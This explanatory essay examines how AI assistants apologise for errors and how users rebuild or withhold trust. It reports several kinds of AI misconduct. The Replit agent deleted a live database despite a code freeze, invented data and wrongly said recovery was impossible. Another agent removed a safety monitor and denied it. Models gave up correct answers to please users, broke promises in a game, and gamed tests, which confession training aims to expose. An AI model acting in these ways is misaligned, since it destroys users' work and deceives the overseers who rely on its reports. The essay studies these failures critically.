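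When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. But it also tended to adopt a plausible wrong answer when the user supplied one. A retrieved sentence worked nearly as well as a user's correction if it contained the answer, but hardly at all otherwise. Objecting without giving the answer is therefore a poor way to fix a missing or mistaken fact in small models like this one. The traveller could have corrected the assistant by quoting the winter timetable, but she was asking because she didn't know it.

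Allowing the model to say that it did not know helped a little. It said so for 94% of the persistent errors, but also for 62% of the correct answers it had kept. It was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to express doubt after one of these errors as after one of these correct answers, so its doubt was nearly as weak a signal of error as its apologies.

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model's behaviour after an apology matches the apology, because a model that had betrayed its partner could apologise and then choose whether to betray it again. In the version with compensation, each model had 30 chances to take on part of its partner's penalty after a betrayal.

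| Model | Paid compensation | Cooperated after paying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Claude betrayed its partner again in nine of the 14 games in which it had apologised and accepted a penalty. The penalties were only numbers in a prompt, and the experiment ended after the next move, so the penalty may have had as little consequence for Claude as the apology.

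Some of the broken promises look more like confusion than bad faith. In the game, Option A was betrayal and Option B was cooperation. In all 30 games in which its partner had betrayed it, Mistral apologised, spoke of rebuilding trust, encouraged both players to choose Option A, and then chose it. Claude sometimes made the same mistake, describing a joint move to Option A as cooperation. In these games, the models did what they had proposed, but they had proposed betrayal instead of cooperation. An assistant that promises to check the season and then opens the summer timetable again makes a similar mistake, and the user can't tell from its apology that it will.

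## Evidence from real use: chat logs, interviews, customer surveys and incidents

Some evidence suggests that apologies keep people using a chatbot that makes mistakes. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a US public university, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor, of everything they counted each week, of how much a student would use it the following week. Their conclusion that an apology is worth more than a correct first answer goes well beyond what their data can support.

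### What the chat logs show

Two researchers read 1,882 of the messages and sorted them into 42 categories, such as requests for code or expressions of frustration. GPT-4o then assigned every message in the collection to one of these categories. Three of the categories are for ChatGPT's replies: apologies, stated limitations (such as having no access to current news) and wrong or inconsistent answers.

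For each student and week, Ammari and colleagues counted the messages of each kind. They then fitted a linear regression to predict how many messages the student would exchange with ChatGPT in the following week:

next week's messages = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*₄₂*z*₄₂ + controls

Each *z* is this week's count of one kind of message, measured in standard deviations. Each *b* is the change to expect next week if that count rises by one standard deviation and all the others stay the same. The controls are the emotional tone and average length of the student's prompts. These were the significant coefficients:

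| What happened more often this week | Change in next week's messages |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologised | +30.75 |
| The student asked it to apply a theory or formula | +17.52 |
| The student asked it to edit or improve writing | +9.15 |
| ChatGPT gave a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 |
| The student asked for clarification | −10.00 |
| The student expressed frustration | −11.93 |
| ChatGPT stated a limitation | −12.03 |
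| The student reworded or corrected a request | −12.62 |

The first figure is suspiciously large for the effect of a few polite sentences. The fit that Ammari and colleagues report implies that weekly message totals had a standard deviation of about 35, so an increase of one standard deviation in apologies would predict a rise almost as large as the normal variation in a student's use.

Part of the explanation is that the regression holds everything else constant. Apologies usually come with errors and complaints. If apologies, wrong answers, frustration and reworded requests all rise by one standard deviation in the same week, their coefficients add up to −3.17, so the regression predicts slightly less use after such a week. The figure of +30.75 describes a week with many more apologies but no more errors or complaints, and such weeks must be rare. When predictors rise and fall together,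 their separate effects are hard to estimate, and a regression often produces large coefficients with opposite signs.

Labelling errors may have added to the problem. GPT-4o agreed with human coders least on ChatGPT's replies, with a kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This may be because six of the codebook's eight examples of wrong or inconsistent answers contain an apology. One begins "You are correct, I apologize for the mistake earlier", which the codebook also gives as an example of an apology. GPT-4o could easily have confused these two kinds of reply, one of which has the highest coefficient and the other a negative one.

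None of the 42 labels marks a correct answer, so the regression cannot compare the value of an apology with that of getting the answer right.

Ammari and colleagues also fitted a survival model, which estimates how long each student went on using ChatGPT. Apologies were not a significant predictor. Wrong answers predicted much longer use, with a hazard ratio of 0.01, even though they had predicted fewer messages the next week. Taken literally, that ratio means a 99% lower risk of stopping at any given time. But the model had 23 predictors for only 36 students, far too many for reliable estimates. Each chat history also ended when the student donated it, so even a student who had used ChatGPT that morning counted as having stopped. And students who use a chatbot for longer have more time to run into its errors, so the long use may explain the wrong answers rather than the reverse.

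### Other reasons why students came back

Many of the apologies came after a student objected, so the student had already decided to stay and argue. In one exchange, ChatGPT calculated an average as 11, the student asked whether it was 12.167, and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The student then moved on to the next question. This student was working through a set of problems, could check the answers, and would quite possibly have come back the following week without an apology.

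Students who gave up silently did not prompt ChatGPT to apologise. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same logs, describes a student looking for recent young-adult fiction. ChatGPT recommended a novel that did not exist, with a plot and a publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and left.

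Differences like this can make a useless apology look effective. Suppose 100 students each get a wrong answer. Fifty have an assignment due, so they object and receive an apology, and 80% of them return the next week because they still have work to do. The other 50 leave without objecting, and 40% of them return. Students who received an apology are twice as likely to return, even though the apology had no effect.

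The regression accounts for some of this by including counts of complaints and of several kinds of schoolwork, but it does not include deadlines. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy assignment period could raise both apologies in one week and use in the next. The students' activity did follow the university calendar, dropping during spring break, the summer and the December holidays.

Long conversations also contain more apologies. In one 91-turn conversation, a student was trying to get a piece of low-level code to work. ChatGPT apologised in 15 replies but never produced a working fix, and the student gave up on the problem. The phrase "I apologize" appears only 415 times in the whole collection, so a few sessions like this could considerably affect the result. As Ammari and colleagues describe it, the regression also has no term for the individual student. A student who uses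 ChatGPT heavily every week will receive many apologies one week and send many messages the next, so it will look as if the apologies brought the student back.

Some of the apologies were for correct answers. In a session of 141 turns, a student kept insisting on the wrong answer to a statistics question. ChatGPT changed its answer three times and ended by apologising and accepting the student's. About a hundred turns later, the student insisted on a misspelled file extension. ChatGPT kept its answer but still apologised "for any confusion". The student continued the session in both cases, so a measure of engagement would rate both responses as equally successful.

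Ammari and colleagues recognise much of this. They say that their coefficient cannot separate apologies that come with a correction, those that come without one and those that have become a reflex, so they advise against using the number of apologies as a design target. But they also propose that students get a distinct satisfaction, which they call "repair gratification", from having a failed exchange put right. They argue that the apology coefficient is too large for the correction and the acceptance of responsibility to explain, since it is nearly twice the one for applying a theory. This comparison can't isolate a new kind of satisfaction, because the larger coefficient could equally reflect the value of the corrected answer, the pressure of a deadline and the habits of a few heavy users.

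The logs also end in January 2024, and chatbots have since become much better at homework problems like these. Students today probably have fewer errors to point out, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

Even a real effect on use would not show whether the students were right to come back. In the companion paper, Ammari and colleagues found that only seven of the 36 students openly questioned how far they could trust ChatGPT's answers. Some students became more polite after an error, and one reassured ChatGPT that there was no issue after receiving several wrong answers. They also warn that a warm, confident chatbot can make people less vigilant.

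### An experiment that would settle the question

A company that runs a chatbot could test whether apologies make users more likely to return. The test would have to use questions whose answers software can check, such as arithmetic or short programs. Whenever a user objected to a wrong answer, the chatbot would correct it. For a randomly chosen half of users, it would apologize first, and each user would stay in the same group for several months.

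The apology should appear on the screen but not in the text the model works from, so that it cannot affect the model's later answers. If 80% of users would return the next week anyway, detecting a rise to 82% would take about 6,000 users in each group.

Testing whether apologies keep people using a system that fails them would also require data on what happens after users return, such as how many later wrong answers each user accepted and how many problems each user solved.

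The closest experiment to this one so far is a randomised one on late Uber trips, in which apologies without a coupon had little effect on spending. A late car is very different from a wrong answer, but its result does not support an effect as large as the one in the students' logs.

### Graduate students who stayed without trusting

Chat logs record that people came back, but rarely why. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university about their use of language models. The hour-long interviews took place between May and September 2025. All but one of the students used the models, most often ChatGPT.

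| What the students reported | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Running into invented information | 35 |
| Setting limits on what they would use a model for | 35 |
| Checking answers against other sources | 31 |
| Justifying their use by the time it saved | 29 |
| Losing trust in the models | 25 |
| Thinking of a model in human terms | 25 |
| Giving up on it for some tasks | 22 |
| Justifying their use by the demands of their institution | 17 |

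Many of these students had lost trust in the tool but kept using it. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that anything has repaired a person's trust. People may keep using a tool because it saves time on tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to spot.

One doctoral student relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming until two failures changed their habits. In the first, the student spent two hours writing prompts without success, then learned the method from documentation and videos in half an hour. In the second, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because the model had written a function that generated the expected result. The student now uses the model only after other sources have failed, and for work that does not need to be completely accurate. This selective reliance is close to what Lee and See mean by specific trust, and it developed without any trust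 repair from the model.

Viana and colleagues also speculate about why people stay. They suggest that coping with failures may deepen a person's commitment, because people tend to value what they have put effort into. They also suggest that people who treat a model as a person may excuse its errors as human mistakes, and that flattery from the model may make this easier. They base these ideas on other researchers' findings and concede that interviews are badly suited to measuring such effects.

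Their own data give the conjectures only limited support. Forgiveness is not among the five justifications they counted. One student calls the model "he", thanks it and feels it deserves respect, but also says that it is a mathematical framework and cannot be trusted. The student's politeness has evidently not led to trust. As for effort, 22 students stopped using the model for some tasks after it failed. One stopped using it to find research papers because weeding out the fake ones took as long as searching properly.

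Someone who has spent months developing prompts and checks for a system may still be reluctant to leave it. To test whether this reluctance comes from attachment, researchers could offer such users an equally good rival that accepts all their existing prompts. If they still preferred the old system, that would suggest attachment. If they switched readily, they had probably stayed to avoid starting again.

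Viana and colleagues favor pressure as the explanation for continued use, and even describe a regime of mandatory use. This is too strong for their sample, since fewer than half of the students cited institutional demands and one used no language models at all. But pressure may plausibly explain why some people keep using a tool they distrust, and an apology would be irrelevant to them. The interview guide contains no question about apologies, so the study can't show how much difference apologies made.

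### Continued use as a measure of success

Research on customer service mostly treats continued use as the goal. Gu, Zhang and Zeng (2024), in *Exploring the mechanism of sustained consumer trust in AI chatbots*, studied how a company can maintain consumers' trust after its chatbot fails them. *AI chatbot service recovery quality and customer experience* reports two surveys, of 159 Americans and 269 students in Malaysia, on how a chatbot's attempt to make up for a failure relates to people's intention to keep using it. In *Addressing Consumer Needs*, which covers voice assistant failures, the outcomes are satisfaction and the intention to use the brand.

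Seo (2024), in *Comparing the Effects of Courteous vs. Humorous Apologies for Chatbot Service Recovery*, measured the same kind of outcome in an online experiment. The courteous apology made the chatbot seem more sincere than the joking one did. People who found it sincere were more satisfied with how it handled the failure, and satisfied people were more inclined to keep using it.

A company can reasonably want to know these things, but customers may not do what they say they intend to do. As with the shop chatbot, these outcomes also don't measure whether the customer would have been better off going elsewhere.

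Suppose a chatbot fails 100 customers. If it says nothing, 50 of them try it again and 50 ask a human agent. If it apologises, 70 try it again and 30 ask the agent. The agent solves 90% of problems, and the chatbot solves 30% on the second attempt. Without the apology, the chatbot solves 15 customers' problems and the agent solves 45, for a total of 60. With the apology, the chatbot solves 21 and the agent solves 27, for a total of 48. The apology therefore leads 20 more customers to try the chatbot again and leaves 12 more with an unsolved problem.

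The measure is least suitable where a wrong answer can injure someone. Chen, Luo and Yin recruited 512 people for an experiment on failures in online health consultations (*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*). They tested how the explanation of the failure, social support and human-like design affected the repair of trust and participants' intentions. On such a scale, a patient who decides to see a human doctor after a bad answer would look like a failed repair, although this may be the safest decision.

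Continued use also hides changes in how people use a system. The doctoral student who had come to use ChatGPT only as a last resort was still a user, and so were the others who had dropped it only for some tasks. A company that counted active accounts would have missed their loss of trust. The company would need to know which tasks people had stopped bringing to the chatbot, and whether the chatbot did those tasks badly.

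It is also unclear whether a human-like manner makes customers more forgiving. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, argue that it raises expectations of competence and responsibility, so customers may react more strongly when the chatbot fails. They offer this argument as a reason to study the question, and their prediction is the opposite of the interview study's conjecture about forgiveness.

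### The deleted database

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an AI agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all code changes. Lemkin said the agent had also fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), which reproduces one of his posts.

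When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote a long confession saying that it had panicked, run commands without permission and violated his trust (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) quotes it as calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part".

This recorded the offence better than most chatbot apologies do, listing what the agent had done and which instructions it had broken. But the agent was wrong about what mattered most to Lemkin, whether he could get his data back. The engineer Vanlightly writes in a blog post that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, tried to restore the earlier version and recovered everything. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, quotes an article that credits Replit with the recovery instead. A user who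 took the agent's remorse as a sign that it was now reliable might have believed the data was lost and never tried to restore it.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" was not much help either, because it describes a human state of mind and gives nobody a way to prevent the next deletion. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, was more informative. In a 20 July post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never be possible. His statement pointed to a missing barrier between development and production, which engineers can build. He also said that the company had backups and would give Lemkin a refund.

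Despite the agent's confession, Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again. His reaction seems reasonable, since the agent had ignored an explicit order and, by his account, invented data. Lemkin posted screenshots of the confession, which may have helped prompt the company's public response within days.

One angry customer's statement is weak evidence about what other people do, and it doesn't show whether he used the product again. Vanlightly came across a similar case a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Cases like these become known because the damage is dramatic and the victim publishes the conversation. People who accept an agent's apology and go back to work have little reason to post about it, so news reports can't show how common that is.

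## What an honest assistant should say and do after a mistake

Replit's agent confessed at length but still misled its user about whether he could get his data back, which was what he most needed to know. After an error, a user has to decide what to do about the wrong answer, which other answers to doubt, and whether to keep using the system for that kind of task. A reply that helps with these decisions can be short, and it may well leave the user trusting the system less.

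### Whether to say sorry

People expect an apology from anyone who has wasted their time, and "sorry" adds only one word. An assistant that leaves it out could seem indifferent, and a user who feels slighted may not read the correction carefully.

But the word gives the user no information about the next answer, and it can suggest remorse that the assistant doesn't have. Magnus and colleagues mention the radical solution of building chatbots that never use first-person pronouns. Such a chatbot would tell the traveller "The ferry time above is wrong" without anything that looked like an apology. The drawback is that "I" is also the clearest way to say whose mistake it was. If the traveller had suggested a time too, "the ferry time above" could mean either one. Magnus and colleagues accept that first-person language may have practical uses and do not insist on a ban.

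Saying "sorry" once after a confirmed error seems a reasonable compromise. The assistant should not add that it feels terrible, or apologise when its answer was right. Language models often apologise without changing their answer, which teaches users to ignore apologies. If the error did serious harm, the company should apologise in its own name, because it can pay for the damage and change the system.

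### Naming the error and how far it reaches

When an assistant corrects a mistake, it should state both the wrong claim and the right one. A traveller who has already copied the wrong time, 18:40, into her calendar then knows what to change, which "I apologise for the confusion" wouldn't tell her.

The user also needs to know what else the error affects. Suppose the assistant had given her three bus times before the wrong ferry time. If it gets 10% of times wrong and its errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the three bus times is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it used summer timetables out of season for all four times, the bus times are probably all wrong. Telling her this would help her more than an apology would. Such warnings matter even more when an agent carries out a long task. If it misreads a column of prices early on, every later total may be wrong, and the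 user may see only the totals.

An assistant can't always tell how far an error reaches. OpenAI (2025) noted in an earlier version of its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models, that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Copilot had to ask what the topic was, so it apparently couldn't see the answer that had cost its user $130, but it didn't tell the user that.

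Guessing about the damage can also make things worse, as happened when Replit's agent ruled out recovery. The assistant should therefore say what it has checked and what it hasn't, for example "I've rechecked today's bus times, but I can't see our earlier conversations." It should put the possible errors with the worst consequences first, because they would be easy to miss in a list of everything that might be wrong.

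### Giving a cause the system may not know

An explanation of a mistake helps the user predict the next error if it is true, but an assistant can easily produce a false one. Magnus and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asked a chatbot running the Llama model why it couldn't link to its sources. It replied that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons and said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links, but that it didn't know the reasons for that policy. The user couldn't tell whether the second explanation was truer than the first.

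In another example, Google's Gemini wrote a story about a male surgeon and, when the user questioned this, blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". A person might give that explanation, but Gemini gave no evidence that the same thing had happened inside the model.

An assistant can explain a mistake more reliably when its software keeps a record of what it did. The traveller can check "The page I used is headed Summer", but not "I read too quickly". Without a record, the assistant should say that it doesn't know why it was wrong. This is useful because a user who doesn't know the cause can't tell which other answers share it, and so should check more of them. Many people will still find the admission unsatisfying, and may prefer a confident explanation.

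### Promising to do better

Before receiving the question, Copilot told the user who had lost $130 that it would "make sure I provide the correct information this time".

No assistant can guarantee that its answers will be correct, and a user who believes such a promise will check them less, even though the mistake was a reason to check more. Promises do have some merit, since people may take them as a sign of concern.

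The assistant can promise a procedure instead of a result. It can tell the traveller, "I'll give the dates printed on each timetable I use." It can usually keep that promise for the rest of the conversation, and she can see whether it has. If it then gives a bus time without dates, she knows to check. For later conversations, it should promise only what its software supports, such as saving a note that it will read next time. It shouldn't say that someone will look into the error unless a report goes to someone.

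### Holding a correct answer against an objection

Even when users are good at spotting errors, most of their objections may be mistaken. Suppose an assistant is right 96% of the time, and users object to half of its wrong answers and to 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they object to 20 of the 40 wrong ones and to 48 of the 960 right ones. So 48 of the 68 objections, about 71%, are to right answers. If the assistant conceded every time, it would spoil 48 right answers and fix at most 20 wrong ones.

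But the objection has also raised the chance of an error from 4% to 29%, which is a good reason to look again. An assistant that defends a wrong answer may talk the user out of a true belief. Users often know things that the assistant doesn't, so it should accept their account of what they meant and treat a specific source, such as the board at the pier, as evidence. If the user just says "You're wrong", however forcefully, the assistant has reason to recheck its answer but not to change it.

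If a second check supports the original answer, the assistant should keep it, say what it checked and not apologise. It might write: "I looked at the winter timetable again, and it still shows 17:15. Is there a date on the board at the pier?" The traveller can use the date to find out whether the timetable or the board is out of date.

### When to advise checking, stopping or going elsewhere

How unreliable an assistant must be before it should send users elsewhere depends on the alternatives. Suppose that missing the last bus would cost the traveller two hours, and that the harbour office gives the right time 95% of the time after a ten-minute wait. Asking the office costs her 10 minutes plus 5% of 120 minutes, or 16 minutes on average. Relying on the assistant costs her

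(1 − *p*) × 120 minutes,

where *p* is the share of bus times that it gets right. The two costs are equal when *p* is about 87%. Below that, the assistant should send her to the office. If she can check a printed timetable in one minute, it should tell her to do that instead.

An assistant rarely has access to its own *p*, but its developer can measure it for common kinds of question. Repeated failures in one conversation are also evidence about *p*. Under the warehouse checker's rule, a method that has failed on all *k* attempts has a 1 / (*k* + 2) chance of working next time. That is 20% after three failures and about 6% after 15. ChatGPT apologised in 15 replies to the student whose code it never fixed. After the third failure, it could have said that its approach wasn't working and suggested consulting the documentation or someone who knew the language.

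Giving up early and referring the user elsewhere can be a mistake. Each failed attempt to fix a bug may rule out a cause, and some users have nobody else to ask. Referrals can also protect the company more than the user. If an assistant adds "consult a professional" to every answer about health, the phrase doesn't help users tell which answers are doubtful. To make a referral useful, the assistant should name the source to consult and explain why this question needs it.

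### The ferry reply, rewritten

The assistant's reply to the traveller was roughly: "I'm so sorry! I read the wrong timetable. I'll check the season from now on. The last ferry leaves at 17:15." A better reply would be:

> "The last ferry on Sunday leaves at 17:15, not 18:40. I gave you the time from the summer timetable, but the winter timetable runs from 1 October to 31 March. I'm sorry about that. I could make the same mistake with buses and trains, so I'll give the dates of any timetable I use. I suggest checking the last departure of the day with the operator, because you'd be stranded if I got it wrong."

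| Original | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The right time comes last | The right time comes first, next to the wrong one | She needs it most and may stop reading |
| "I'm so sorry!" | "Sorry about that" | It is polite without claiming strong feelings |
| "I read the wrong timetable" | Names both timetables and gives dates | She can check the explanation |
| "I'll check the season from now on" | "I'll give the dates of any timetable I use" | She can see whether it keeps the promise |
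| No warning | Mentions buses and trains | She learns which other answers to doubt |
| No advice | Suggests checking the last departure | She checks where an error would cost her most |

The new reply would have given her two chances to avoid missing the bus. She might have noticed that the bus time had summer dates or no dates next to it, and she would have had a reason to check it anyway. The assistant can give this reply only if it has a record of the timetables it used. If it doesn't, it should say that it can't tell where the 18:40 time came from.

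The rewritten reply is also nearly four times as long as the original, so people in a hurry may skip the warning. Researchers could test this by giving travellers one reply or the other, followed by a wrong bus time, and counting how many notice the error.

### The cost of dwelling on faults

Replies like this might scare people away from useful tools. Algorithm aversion can already lead people to reject the better adviser, and an assistant that kept bringing up its faults could make this worse.

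A specific warning can help a user find errors faster than a general one. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, the assistant gets five wrong, and checking an answer takes two minutes. If the assistant adds "I may be wrong" to every answer and she checks them all, she spends 200 minutes catching five errors, or 40 minutes per error. If it warns her only about its ten answers on timetables, and four of the five errors are among them, she spends 20 minutes catching four errors, or five minutes per error. In practice, she would probably start to ignore the general warning and miss all five errors.

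The assistant can also say what the error does not affect. If it mixed up two timetables, a traveller has no new reason to doubt its translation of a menu. Once the assistant has corrected an error and explained what it affects, it does not need to mention the error again unless the same problem comes up.

Even if an assistant takes these measures, some users will leave because it admitted a mistake, perhaps for a rival that makes just as many mistakes but discloses fewer.

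### What developers tell their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI's models should not tell people what they think those people want to hear. This counts against abandoning a correct answer because a user objects. Honesty and transparency also include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An assistant that follows this would admit an error and not invent a cause for it.

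OpenAI made two related changes in August, listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). It clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which mistaken objections often contain, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI used to list misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks but now groups them as failures originating with GPT, a change that may make it harder to describe errors clearly. He would like to keep the distinction, which also helps users decide how to respond to an error. OpenAI's earlier example of a misaligned goal was a model that deletes all of a user's files after being told to "clean up my desktop", and its example of an execution error was a model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The first user should restrict what the model can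 do, and the second should check its figures.

In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document describing the values and character it wants its models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-criticism. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the document's view that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us", including what they say about themselves. A set of notes on the document, also called *Claude's Constitution*, quotes it as saying that the risks of too much caution are also "just as real to us" as the risks of harm or dishonesty. Together, these passages favour a plain admission over a denial or a long display of regret.

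Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models is mainly about keeping humans in control. It should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported in September 2026 that, under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would help repair trust, because a user can respond more easily to an open failure than to a task that only looks finished.

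Rules like these are better evidence of what a company wants its models to do than of what the models actually do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and it said the same about the previous year's version.

### Training models to disclose their failures

A model trained to get high scores may learn to hide its failures if admitting them lowers the score. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes a way around this. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession, on request, after its main answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a coding test loses no reward by admitting it.

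The researchers tried this on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the figure doesn't show how often it failed to confess after misbehaving. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. The training made the confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model often confessed honestly without it.

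The method is better suited to failures that the model can recognise, such as ignoring an instruction or gaming a test, than to ordinary mistakes. An assistant that mistook the summer timetable for the winter one could sincerely report that it had followed every instruction. Users also see a confession only if the developer shows it to them. Developers could, for example, add a warning to an answer whenever the confession reports a problem.

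AI systems still sometimes hide their failures. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In the terms used for people, the denial was an integrity failure, and a user who relied on the agent's account would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Who gains from the wording

The company that writes the rules for an assistant's apologies also earns money when people keep using the assistant. The company can easily test several replies and keep the one that brings back the most users, which may be the least accurate. In one experiment above, a scripted announcement of a model update raised trust more than an apology did. In another, people relied more on an AI that blamed an outside cause.

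*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, a marketing study, presents blaming the customer as a useful tactic. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested what they call a mirroring strategy, in which a company denies responsibility for a chatbot's failure and blames it on misuse by the public. They had 586 Americans read a news report about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The report blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. Participants then read a response in which the airline blamed the customers, with or without an expression of empathy, and rated the airline's reputation on a seven-point scale.

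| Who the news report blamed | Blames customers, no empathy | Blames customers, with empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.96 | 4.28 |
| The airline, the chatbot or its developers | 3.46 | 4.29 |

The airline's reputation was worse when its excuse contradicted the news report, but only if the airline showed no empathy. Empathy therefore helped the airline most when readers had the most reason to doubt it, raising its reputation by 0.83 points, compared with 0.32 when the excuse did not contradict the report.

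Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that blaming customers kindly can significantly reduce damage to a company's reputation. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a company which blames its customers does better if it is kind about it. Every participant read a denial, so the results don't show whether the airline would have done better by apologising or saying nothing. The participants also hadn't lost money because of the chatbot, and a customer who had might resent sympathy from a company that blamed her for its error.

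Sometimes the customer is to blame, for instance if she tricked the chatbot into breaking its rules. The company may then say so, but it should have evidence, such as the text of the conversation. The danger is a standard reply that blames users regardless of what happened.

Honesty can still benefit a company, since a customer who discovers a false excuse may leave for good, and businesses that build on an assistant have reason to prefer one that reports its errors. But these incentives are weak when users can't tell that an answer was wrong. To resist the temptation to make false excuses, a company could choose replies by how many later errors users catch and how many good answers they accept, instead of by return visits. It could also forbid the assistant to mention a cause, update or fix that no record supports, and let outsiders check a sample of the assistant's replies.

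### Why the company remains responsible

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission," and the tribunal ruled against the airline in February 2024.

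Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, on a page the chatbot's answer had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Telling users to verify an assistant's answers may save them from a loss, but a company can't count on that advice to remove its own responsibility.

There are good reasons for this result besides the law. The airline chose to use the chatbot, could have tested it on common questions about fares, and could change it once it knew of the error. Moffatt could do none of these things, and the chatbot had no money to compensate him. Magnus and colleagues add that designers have an interest in making clear who is responsible for a chatbot's failures, because this helps people trust the system to the right degree.

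The ruling has limits. It came from a small claims tribunal, whose decisions other courts need not follow, and the award was only about 812 Canadian dollars, too small to matter much to an airline by itself. It also concerned a company's own chatbot giving false information about the company's fares. A general assistant that gives the wrong time for a ferry is a harder case, since its developer doesn't run the ferry and has usually warned users that answers may be wrong.

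Whatever a court would decide, the assistant should not present itself as the party to hold responsible. If its error cost the user money, it should tell her how to report the error and complain to the company, and help her save the conversation as evidence.
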